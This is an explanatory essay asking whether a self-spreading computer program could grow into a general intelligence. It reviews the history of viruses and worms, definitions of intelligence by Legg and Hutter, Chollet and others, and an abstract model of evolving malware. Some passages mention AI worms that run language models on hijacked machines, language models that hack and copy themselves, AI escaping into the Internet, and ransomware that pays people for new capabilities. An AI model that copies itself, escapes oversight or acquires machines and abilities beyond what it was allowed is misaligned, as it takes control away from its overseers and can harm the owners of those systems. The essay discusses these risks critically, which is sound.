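# Could a self-spreading program grow into a general intelligence?

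## The claim that a self-spreading program could become intelligent

A self-spreading program is software that copies itself to other programs or machines. Such software has existed since at least 1971, when Bob Thomas at the American firm BBN Technologies built Creeper, an experiment that copied itself between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Most later examples do only a few narrow things. They spread, and many also steal, encrypt or delete data. A recurring idea in fiction, and occasionally in technical writing, is that a program that kept spreading, growing and taking in functions from the software around it could become generally intelligent without anyone having designed it to be. A generally intelligent program would be able to learn and to solve many kinds of new problems.

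### Viruses, worms, malware and botnets

A virus inserts its code into other programs and runs when they run. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1994) wrote that viruses of the time were typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, at most a page or two of plain text. A worm runs on its own and copies itself across a network, without altering other programs.

Malware is software written to act against the interests of a computer's owner. Much of it never copies itself, and not all worms are malware. The first programs called worms, which John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory described in 1982, moved between office workstations to deliver mail and reclaim file space.

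A botnet is a set of hijacked computers under common control. Some worms build botnets by leaving a hidden entrance on each machine, through which the worm's author can send commands. Botnets are the most obvious way for a spreading program to get a lot of hardware.

### Copying, disguise, new functions and self-improvement

When people say that a worm "grows", "mutates" or "evolves", they may mean any of four processes. The claim that a worm could become intelligent is appealing largely because it confuses these processes with one another.

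Copying a program increases the number of instances without changing what each one can do. Spafford cited reports from the early 1990s that the number of infected systems was doubling roughly every year. But a virus on a million machines can do only what it could do on one, except for what many machines can do together, such as flooding a website with traffic.

A polymorphic virus rewrites or encrypts its own code in each copy, so that scanners looking for a fixed pattern of bytes miss it, but its behaviour stays the same. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) call this "cryptic variation" and contrast it with functional variation, where behaviour differs between copies. They point out that once defenders learn to recognise the behaviour, every disguised copy is equally exposed.

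A program gains a function when it can do something its ancestors could not, such as compress a file or search a disk. Malware has gained many functions, but Spafford called human programmers the only source of change in computer viruses. Seventeen years later, Iliopoulos and colleagues still knew of no malware that changed its own functions by design from one generation to the next, though they listed a few cases in which accidental corruption had produced a working variant.

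Self-improvement is a change a system makes to itself that raises its ability to solve problems. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) ranks three levels of self-change. The lowest is self-modification, which improves nothing, as when a virus disguises itself. The next is ordinary self-improvement, such as software tuning its own settings against a fixed measure of success. The highest is recursive self-improvement, in which the system also gets better at improving itself. Extra hardware does not meet his definition of recursive self-improvement. A system that acquires more memory runs better, but it would have to engineer a better kind of memory to qualify.

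Yampolskiy also expects ordinary self-improvement to level off. He imagines a program that optimises other programs for speed and then optimises its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster, the next 3%, and after a few more passes it stops improving. For general-purpose software, it is also hard to define an improvement, since a gain in one area can come with a loss in another.

To become generally intelligent, a program would have to gain functions and probably improve itself. There is abundant evidence that programs copy and disguise themselves, but it is irrelevant to whether they can gain functions or improve themselves.

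### The claim as an argument

Set out in steps, the claim looks like this:

1. A self-spreading program can take in functions from other programs.
2. The added functions can be made to work together.
3. Enough of them amounts to general intelligence, or produces it.
4. The process can run long enough, on enough hardware, before someone stops it.

Therefore a self-spreading program could become generally intelligent without anyone having designed it to be.

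The claim that a self-spreading program could become intelligent is worth arguing about only if "could" means that there is a realistic chance of it happening by this route. If "could" means only that no law of logic or physics forbids it, the claim is almost trivial, since a random string of bytes could also happen to encode a brilliant program.

Premise 1 is plainly true in a weak sense, because any program can use functions that others wrote, such as the operating system's functions for opening a file or sending a message. But accumulation, meaning growth by adding functions taken from other programs, also requires the program to keep each function (or a dependable way of reaching it) and pass it on to its copies. Otherwise, each new copy starts again from nothing.

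Premise 2 concerns integration, which means making added functions work together and choosing the right one for a new problem. Suppose a worm has picked up code that reads spreadsheets and code that plans routes. It cannot yet plan a delivery round from a spreadsheet of addresses. Something has to determine that the task needs both, convert the output of one into input the other accepts, and detect nonsensical results. In ordinary software a programmer does this work. Without a programmer, the work must be done either by rules already in the program or by selection, in which copies with useful combinations outlast the others.

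Premise 3 combines two ideas that need different evidence. "Amounts to" means that general intelligence is just a large and varied enough stock of functions, so the program could become intelligent by adding more of them. "Produces" means that the stock gives rise to something else, such as a learning process that none of the borrowed parts contained. Someone can reject the first idea as naive and still take the second seriously, but they then need to explain what this other thing is and why a collection of file compressors and disk searchers would start it.

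Premise 4 covers time, hardware and opposition. Owners replace and repair their machines, and security companies delete the self-spreading programs they find. A program that gains functions also gets bigger, which makes it slower to copy and easier to notice.

The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the conclusion would have a one in sixteen chance, about 6%. The premises are surely not independent, since a program that integrated its functions well would probably also survive longer, so the figure only illustrates how quickly moderate doubts about each premise lower the probability of the conclusion.

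The claim also requires that nobody designed the program to be intelligent. If someone writes a powerful learning algorithm into a worm and the worm later turns out to be intelligent, the obvious explanation is the algorithm. The spreading may have supplied data and machines, but the case would show that people can build AI and then release it, which few would dispute.

### Three claims that resemble it

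This claim is now easy to confuse with the idea of a worm that carries a trained model, a neural network whose abilities come from training on data. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses hijacked machines to run an open-weight language model, one whose learned numbers anyone can download. The worm can reason about its targets, but that ability comes from training the model's developers completed before the worm existed. Spreading gave the worm more machines to run on.

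A different worry is that an AI that is already intelligent might decide to copy itself, in which case intelligence would come before spreading. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes this case from people deliberately deploying AI worms. It cites the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise place an AI's escape into the Internet after it reaches roughly human level.

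A simple worm can do great damage without any intelligence. In November 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, clogged thousands of machines, a tenth of all the computers on the Internet by one guess at the time. The harm came from uncontrolled copying, since the worm had no destructive instructions and learned nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger think future viruses with some narrow AI could cause a global catastrophe by reaching enough infrastructure, while still being unable to improve themselves.

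One of Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios, which they call self-improving ransomware, is a borderline case. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, might one day hold its own cryptocurrency and pay people to give it new capabilities. The program would gain functions, possibly quickly, but human programmers would write them and fit them into the program. Because the scenario relies on these designers, it avoids the difficulty in premise 2.

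Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses a related view about AI that can evolve. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels hold that such AI might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Their view, if correct, is a reason to worry about evolving software, but not a reason to expect it to become generally intelligent.

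### The Adolescence of P-1

Fiction supplied much of the vocabulary for self-spreading programs before they were common. Spafford credits the first use of "virus" for unwanted computer code to David Gerrold's stories of the early 1970s, which became the novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972). Shoch and Hupp took "worm" from John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). The fullest early story of a self-spreading program becoming intelligent is Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977).

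In Ryan's novel, Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program that follows telecommunications links from one mainframe to the next. It tries to break into each one, remembers its failures to improve later attempts, and installs a copy of itself, with everything it has learned, on each machine it captures. Burgess sends a second program to kill it, hears nothing more and assumes it is gone. Three years later it contacts him in fluent English. By then it occupies 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States, with 5,800 megabytes of storage between them. The program, now called P-1, explains that seeking resources and avoiding detection had acted on it much as hunger and fear act on an animal, and that with enough storage these drives made it self-aware.

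The novel's story is looser than the four-premise argument, but it hardly needs premise 1. Burgess builds learning into P-1 from the start, after reading about a set of matchboxes that can learn to play tic-tac-toe. P-1 then grows mainly by gaining machines and experience, so the story depends mostly on hardware.

The magazine *BYTE* objected in 1981 that 1970s mainframes could not have supported such an intelligence, and suggested setting the book in the 1990s with imaginary future machines. It was right about the mainframes, which had about 0.3 megabytes each on average. But P-1's 5,800 megabytes is less than the working memory of an ordinary laptop today. Viruses have had single machines of that size to run on for many years without becoming intelligent, so lack of storage is not what separates them from P-1.

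### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. He and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the 25-member panel, which also included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz and Andrew Ng. Panel members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

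The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that scientists at this meeting pointed to worms and viruses that defy extermination and so might be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. It also reported that they generally discounted the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the Internet.

The chairs' own account contains neither remark. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, about a "coming singularity", and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They discuss malware in a passage on the near-term misuse of AI, where they find it "not difficult to imagine" future viruses and worms that draw on richer learning and reasoning, and urge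 research on defences before criminals develop such malware. Their account describes people using AI for hostile ends, not a worm becoming intelligent by itself.

The cockroach comparison comes from a newspaper's paraphrase that names no speaker. The article does not contradict the chairs' report, and a reporter who interviewed participants may well have heard things that the chairs left out of a short summary. Horvitz and Selman called their report interim and noted that the final one had not yet appeared. AAAI's page on the panel lists only the chairs' report, a set of slides and the newspaper article.

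Even taken at face value, the cockroach comparison gives the claim little support. Cockroaches are known for being hard to kill, and a worm can become hard to kill by copying itself widely onto machines that nobody maintains, without becoming more intelligent. The panel's reported doubt that intelligence could spring from the Internet also does little to refute the claim. That doubt is about the network as a whole, whereas the four-premise argument is about a particular program that spreads and collects functions. The doubt also dates from 2009, well before large language models, so it is limited evidence about what programs can do now.

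### Defenders and critics in print

Few writers have discussed the claim at length. No poll of researchers on it appears to exist, so anyone who calls it "implausible" is judging the argument and cannot cite a measured consensus.

Pavel Kraikivski, a systems biologist at Virginia Tech, gives the clearest defence of this claim in *Seeding the Singularity for A.I* (2019). He proposes that machine intelligence might grow by itself from a level comparable to that of bacteria, without first having to match humans. The program would need to learn from data, acquire new skills and replicate. He cites computer viruses and worms as proof that programs can replicate. He suggests that programs could gain new skills by exchanging functions and combining them, somewhat as sexual reproduction mixes genes. This suggestion comes close to premises 1 and 2.

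Kraikivski offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no experiment. He allows that growth might come in jumps separated by long periods of stagnation. His program would also rely on a good deal of human design. People would supply the initial rules and the first computing resources, and would build in both learning and the goal of developing better tools, which he says existing algorithms lack. In his examples of successful combination, such as stacking layers in a neural network or joining three machine-learning methods to analyse medical data, researchers chose the parts and fitted them together. These examples support the idea that combined functions can be powerful, but they don't show whether a program could combine them unaided.

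Lewis (2013) made a more philosophical argument in *Thoughts On The Relationship Between Life and Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic. He argued that intelligence requires goals, that goals first arise only in living systems shaped by natural selection, and that computer viruses count as living because they reproduce and resist deletion. He concluded that intelligent software should be possible if someone makes living software. Lewis withdrew the argument in May 2014, writing that he had been carried away by evolution and self-organising systems.

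Readers had raised two objections that do not depend on how one defines life. One argued that viruses could not become intelligent on their own, because evolving an intelligence from scratch would take an astronomical amount of computing and any viable intelligence has a minimum size. This is an objection to premise 4. Another wrote that almost any programmer can write software that copies or modifies itself, but progress towards AI requires specifying exactly how the program should modify itself. Lewis's argument does not address this. At best it explains why a virus might have something like a goal of surviving, which is very different from being able to solve new problems.

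The earliest relevant rejection is Spafford's, though it concerns whether a virus could evolve and doesn't address intelligence. He thought someone could conceivably program a virus to evolve new functions. But he expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system, so it might never run on enough machines to evolve. His estimate applies to the personal computers of the early 1990s.

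Iliopoulos and colleagues thought that earlier writers had dismissed evolving malware too quickly. They proposed that a program could gain new functions by adopting some of the working code already on every machine, so it would not need the means to invent them. This is the closest thing in print to a technical case for premise 1, but they predicted only malware that would be hard for behaviour-based security software to detect, partly because selection would favour copies that act like harmless programs.

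## Many functions and general intelligence compared

Testing premise 3 requires a definition of general intelligence, and researchers have never agreed on one. In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent colleagues to define intelligence, and each gave a somewhat different answer. Three definitions from AI research are precise enough to apply to a program that only gains functions, but the program would count as more intelligent under some of them than under others.

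### Legg and Hutter's formula

The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

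$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent whose intelligence the formula measures.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a job. After each action it gives the agent an observation and a reward.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
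- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect the limit on reward. The summation sign adds up the results for all of them.

The result, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's expected success across all these environments, with simple ones counting most.

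One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one head is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but a player who keeps track of past results can also do well with biased coins, and so earns rewards in more environments.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. The learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in an enormous number of environments.

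By this measure, a program that gains functions one at a time improves very slowly. Suppose a worm collected 1,000 functions, each perfect for one environment that takes 100 bits to describe. Together they could add at most 1,000 × 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−28, to a score that cannot exceed 1. Functions for very simple environments would add more, but even the crude learner does well in those. The agent also has to work out from its observations and rewards what kind of environment it is in. A worm that had an ideal function for every environment, but couldn't tell which one to run, would do badly in most of them.

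The exact numbers are not very reliable. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the formula. The weights also rest on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this basis, though it supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments. The figure of 8 × 10^−28 is meaningless without the weights, but a specialist like Deep Blue would still score badly under any weighting spread across many different environments.

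### Chollet on skill and learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can give a program any level of skill at a known task, either by writing the solution into it or by supplying unlimited training data. Neither method necessarily makes the program better at tasks the developers did not foresee.

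In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from the practised ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

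Chollet's formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces, each of which handles one task. During training, a skill program responds to a situation, and the task returns a score and feedback. The intelligent system uses the feedback to update itself and write a new skill program. During evaluation, the last skill program faces new situations without help from the intelligent system. The program's average score measures its skill, but intelligence is a property of the system that wrote it.

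In Chollet's terms, nearly every function that a worm could take from ordinary software is a skill program. A file compressor, for example, is the product of an engineer's thinking. Chollet says that a hand-written program of this kind is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. A worm could have a thousand such functions without having any of the thought processes that produced them.

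He also describes a table that stores situations together with the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and takes the action stored with it. With enough entries, the program could master any video game for which someone could generate unlimited data. But its ability to cope with unfamiliar situations depends on the rule for judging similarity, and adding entries does not improve the rule. A worm that collects functions is adding entries, so this is a serious problem for accumulation.

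The history of game-playing programs supports Chollet, who concludes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". In the 1970s many researchers thought a program would need general reasoning to play chess well, because people use such reasoning to play it. Deep Blue won by searching through moves, and its designers learned little that applied beyond similar board games. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2, a video game, and beat top human players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

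If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, as Chollet defines it, then a stock of skills cannot amount to intelligence, and half of premise 3 is settled. A defender of the claim could reject this definition, which Chollet himself does not present as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. This weaker point is enough for the objection to accumulation, because a program that cannot learn to do anything new lacks something that general intelligence includes.

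Systems with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's benchmark, found some that differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

### A score made of ten abilities

The definition most favourable to accumulation is a recent one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on mental tests. The ten abilities are:

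- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

Because the score is a sum, a program can raise it one part at a time. A worm that took an algebra package from one program and a speech recogniser from another would gain marks in mathematics and auditory processing, even if it could never use the two together. Legg and Hutter had made the same criticism of an earlier proposal to give machines human intelligence tests. Those tests are designed on the assumption that the person taking them is not a collection of algorithms written for common test questions. Legg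 and Hutter thought a computer that was such a collection could get a respectable IQ score while being almost useless at anything else.

Even so, two abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list are obstacles for a worm with only fixed functions. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that learned habits and scripts cannot handle alone. Storing long-term memories means continually learning from recent experience. A plain database could get some of the memory marks by recalling text exactly, but a fixed stock of functions would fail most of the rest. If the worm had perfect functions for all the other abilities, which is a very generous assumption, it would score a little over 80%.

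*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives a reason not to treat an average score of 80% as close to general intelligence. It treats human intelligence as adequate performance across all the main abilities together, because an extreme weakness in one usually impairs the whole person. An ordinary average hides such a weakness. A system with eight perfect abilities and two at zero averages 80%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) is zero. Zero is probably too harsh, since a system with amnesia can still be useful. But calling a program 80% generally intelligent is misleading if it cannot solve new problems or learn from its failures.

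### Why more functions make the search longer

All three definitions leave open how a program could use a large stock of functions on a problem nobody had prepared it for. Suppose it has 1,000 functions, and the problem needs five of them in the right order, each working on the output of the one before. Any function can go in any position, so there are 1,000^5, or 10^15, possible chains. At a million trials a second, trying them all would take about 32 years. Doubling the stock to 2,000 functions would multiply the number of chains by 2^5, or 32, and the search would take about 1,000 years.

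New functions can let the program solve problems that no chain of the old functions could solve. But every problem the old functions could already solve now takes longer, unless the program can ignore the new ones.

Trying everything is the crudest possible method, and a little guidance makes an enormous difference.

| Situation | Trials needed at most | Time at a million trials a second |
|---|---:|---:|
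| 1,000 functions, chains of five | 10^15 | 32 years |
| 2,000 functions, chains of five | 3.2 × 10^16 | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 functions, chains of six | 10^18 | 32,000 years |
| 1,000 functions, chains of five, but only one function in ten can follow any given function | 10^11 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 functions, chains of five, with a reliable signal after each correct step | 5,000 | 5 milliseconds |

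In the last two rows the program has no more functions than in the first. What it has is information about which functions fit together, or about whether it is getting closer to a solution. This information is worth far more than a larger stock, and a worm doesn't acquire it just by copying more code. (Code can also fail to run at all once someone moves it into another program, which the example ignores.)

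A botnet of a million machines could speed up the search, getting through the chains of five in about 17 minutes. But it would take about 32,000 years to solve a problem that needed eight functions, because each extra step multiplies the time by the number of functions and the botnet only divides it by a fixed amount.

The example is also unrealistic in other ways, some of which make the search look harder than it would be and others easier. Many problems have more than one solution, and if a thousand of the five-function chains worked, a random search would find one in about 12 days on average. But most functions need settings as well as a place in the chain, and a trial that involves sending an email and waiting for a reply takes much longer than a millionth of a second. Trial and error also depends on recognising success. This is easy when compressing a file, because the program can check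 that the result is smaller and unpacks correctly. When planning a delivery round or diagnosing a fault in a factory, recognising a good answer may take much of the same knowledge as finding one.

### Block's lookup table

A program could store every answer in advance instead of searching for solutions. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) uses this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to ask whether intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagines a team that lists every conversation a person could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. The team loads the list into a simple machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, using only conversations that match everything said so far, until the hour is up.

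This machine would give a sensible reply to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which gives him brilliant moves but is no evidence that he can play chess.

Block's machine is a hard case because it takes accumulation as far as it can go. If only what a system can do matters, a large enough table would be intelligent, at least in conversation. Legg and Hutter accept this, because they care whether an agent succeeds across a huge range of environments, not whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Block argues that it matters how a system produces its answers. He allows that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems could be intelligent,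 even if people had built them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

Assessing the claim about worms doesn't require settling this dispute. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, with about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, so this number doesn't weaken it. But a worm would have to store its table on real computers and find the entries somewhere. The software on the world's machines does not contain prepared answers to most new problems, and a worm would not add them by spreading.

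Block suggests that a smaller table of conversations might do reasonably well if combined with tricks like those in a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Such tricks might fool people in ordinary conversation, since people are often inattentive, but he thinks they only postpone the explosion in the number of cases.

Block also considers a proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, to count a system as intelligent only if it avoids an exponential explosion of search. He objects that human minds may also fail to avoid the explosion and only postpone it for long enough. The chain-counting example is open to the same objection. A generally intelligent program would need a way of choosing among its functions that was good enough for the problems it met, even if it was not perfect.

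### An operating system, an app store and a model with tools

An operating system has thousands of functions, far more than any virus, and programmers have taken great care to make them work together. Its scheduler even allocates processor time among programs, but it does so based on priorities and waiting times. If someone wants to know which of two mortgages is cheaper, nothing in the operating system works out that the calculator would help.

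An app store is even broader, with more than a million apps for tasks ranging from identifying birds to filing taxes. Its search box can match words in a request to words in a description, but the customer has to choose an app, move information between apps and notice when a result makes no sense. Adding another 100,000 apps would not enable the store to solve a new problem by itself. A customer with a phone can solve many new problems, mainly because the customer is generally intelligent.

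A language model that uses tools comes much closer to general intelligence. Given an unfamiliar request, it can break the work into steps, call a search engine or a calculator, read the result and change its plan if something looks wrong. The tools may be the same ones the customer has on the phone. Removing half of them would make the model worse at some tasks and unable to do others, but it would still attempt new problems and could sometimes write code to replace a missing tool. Without the model, the tools, like the apps in the store, would do nothing on their own.

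This example also supports part of the claim, because a model that can use tools can often do more when it has more of them. But the model learned to choose among them through training on text and code, often with practice in using tools, and not from the number of tools available. An app store can't make such choices, even though it has far more functions than most models can call on.

### General ability from many limited parts

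A defender of the claim could reply that the human mind is also a collection of parts, none of which is intelligent. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the mind is made of simple "agents" that have no minds of their own. To build a tower of blocks, a child uses an agent called Builder, which activates another called Add, which activates agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky thought intelligence came from a large and varied society of such agents, and that no single principle explained it.

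This view is plausible. Evolutionary psychologists also hold that much of human thinking consists of special-purpose adaptations to problems our ancestors faced. If they are right, evolution has already produced a general intelligence out of limited parts, so nobody can rule out this approach in principle. Chollet thinks the mind is probably neither a bundle of special-purpose programs nor a blank slate that learns everything. He points out that the bundle view once dominated AI so much that textbooks often left out learning until the mid-1980s. He adds that researchers who followed it built many systems that performed their tasks well without being intelligent. That record counts against the simplest version of Minsky's view, in which programmers only need to write enough routines.

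In Minsky's own example, the agents Builder and Add only decide which other agents should act and when. He also endorsed what he called Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert. It holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing existing skills, as well as from new skills. A worm that copied the equivalents of finding, grasping and moving would still need something like Builder to manage them. Minsky's theory therefore supports the idea that intelligence can consist of many simple parts, but it gives no reason to expect that collecting parts would produce the ones that manage the others.

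Evolution and learning organised the functions of the human brain. Its parts evolved in the same bodies, which survived or died according to how well the whole brain worked. A worm's functions would come from programs that different people wrote for different purposes. Selection among copies of the worm might organise those functions over time, but the case for general intelligence would then depend on how well copied programs evolve.

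In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a more modern version of the idea. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as one mind pursuing its goals. Many systems would each perform some task, such as translating text or designing a part, and together they might automate everything people do. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that in this approach, acting as an agent is one optional capability among an expanding set. General intelligence would then be a property of all the systems together.

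Drexler's proposal is probably the best argument for treating breadth as generality. If a competent service existed for every task, a customer would have little reason to care whether any single service was intelligent. One large language model can now provide many services, which complicates the proposal but does not refute the general idea.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, services come from research and development, which creates a new system when a new task needs one. AI could automate more and more of that research, and an automated process that can build a service for any new task is very close to Chollet's intelligent system. This process is what makes the arrangement general. A worm that copied every existing service, but not the means of developing new ones, could do only the tasks that people had already thought of.

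A worm might also become intelligent through emergence, in which a large enough collection of parts produces an organiser that none of them contained. This is the "produces" reading of premise 3. *Is AI Dangerous?*, an opinion piece published by Scientific American in the mid-2010s, considers whether intelligence could emerge from the Internet. It concedes that this sounds like throwing spare parts in a box and hoping for a bicycle, but suggests that the Internet might be different because many of its parts are algorithms that search for patterns and because people's decisions constantly reshape it. It says nobody knows whether a strong AI could emerge this way.

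The Internet is better organised than a box of spare parts. But programs that route data or recommend films are each designed to improve a different measure of success, and improving one of those measures does not push the whole system towards solving new problems. The argument that general intelligence could emerge from many such functions would be much stronger if someone could identify a process that did, because the word "emergence" does not explain how it would happen.

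The easiest way for a worm to get an organiser would be to take a finished one. One of its thousand functions might be a planning program or a trained model that can already choose tools and learn from results. The definitions allow this, and the worm could then be far more capable than any ordinary virus. But it would only be carrying an AI that people had built. That one function would supply nearly all the general ability, and the worm would have had the same ability without collecting the other 999.

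### What ARC scores show

Some machines can now handle unfamiliar tasks, so the claim cannot be rejected on the ground that none can. The evidence comes from a line of tests that Chollet began in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which puts a system into interactive environments it has never seen and counts how many actions it takes to solve them. To beat the test, a system must be at least as efficient in its actions as humans are, averaged over all the private environments.

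People can solve all of the environments. Leading AI models scored below 1% when the foundation released the test in March 2026, but later models have scored far higher. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 87.5% on unseen puzzles from the first ARC test, using a huge amount of computing power. The second version was harder for systems that relied on computing power, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

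Chollet and the foundation said that o3 was not an AGI, and a high score on one test would not establish that it was. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests of this family may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Developers could also train their models on similar puzzles, which is one of the ways Chollet describes of raising skill without raising intelligence. But o3's score on unseen puzzles and the later gains on ARC-AGI-3 make it very hard to maintain that software cannot deal with novelty. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that neural networks generalised only locally, much like his table of stored situations, but he allowed that later systems might do better, and these scores suggest that some now do.

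Developers trained these models, at great expense, to be good at solving problems. None of the models got its ability by spreading or by collecting functions from other programs.

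## How a program can take functions from other programs, and where this fails

Even if a large stock of functions were enough for general intelligence, a self-spreading program would first have to acquire that stock. Premise 1 is that it can take in functions from other programs, and premise 2 is that those functions can then work together. In 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues published the most precise account of how this might happen, a model of evolving malware.

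### A program as a set of functions

The model treats a malicious program $M$ as a set of functions:

$$M = \{M_1, M_2, \ldots, M_N\}$$

Each $M_i$ is something the program can already do, such as copying itself. Iliopoulos and colleagues then add an "evolutionary function", $EF$. Every time the program reproduces, $EF$ has some chance of producing a new function, for example by taking a routine that the operating system offers to all programs, or part of a script. After a number of generations the program looks like this:

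$$M(EF) = \{M_1, M_2, \ldots, M_N, EF, N_1, \ldots, N_m\}$$

$N_1$ to $N_m$ are the functions that $EF$ has added, and they need not be harmful. Selection would then favour copies whose added functions helped them survive.

The model was theoretical. Its authors ran no experiment and knew only of failed attempts by virus writers to build something similar. They predicted malware that would be harder to detect, but made no claim about intelligence. They also thought it entirely possible that evolution would mostly produce harmless forms. They used "complex" behaviour to mean the ability to run on a new kind of machine or pass for an ordinary program.

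The notation also leaves out most of premise 2, because a set doesn't record the order of its members or how they connect. A program that can read spreadsheets and plan routes is the same set of functions whether or not the route planner can use an address from a spreadsheet. Iliopoulos and colleagues come closest to integration when they suggest that borrowed code could replace an existing function if its output were acceptable, for instance if it always returned a number greater than zero. That test is very weak, since a function that returned today's date as a number could pass it and replace one that counted files.

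### The size objection

The model is partly a reply to Spafford's objection that such a virus would probably be larger than the operating system. In most earlier proposals, viruses altered their own machine code at random, which nearly always breaks it. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought that designing a language that tolerated such changes would be a daunting project. Borrowing already debugged code avoids both problems.

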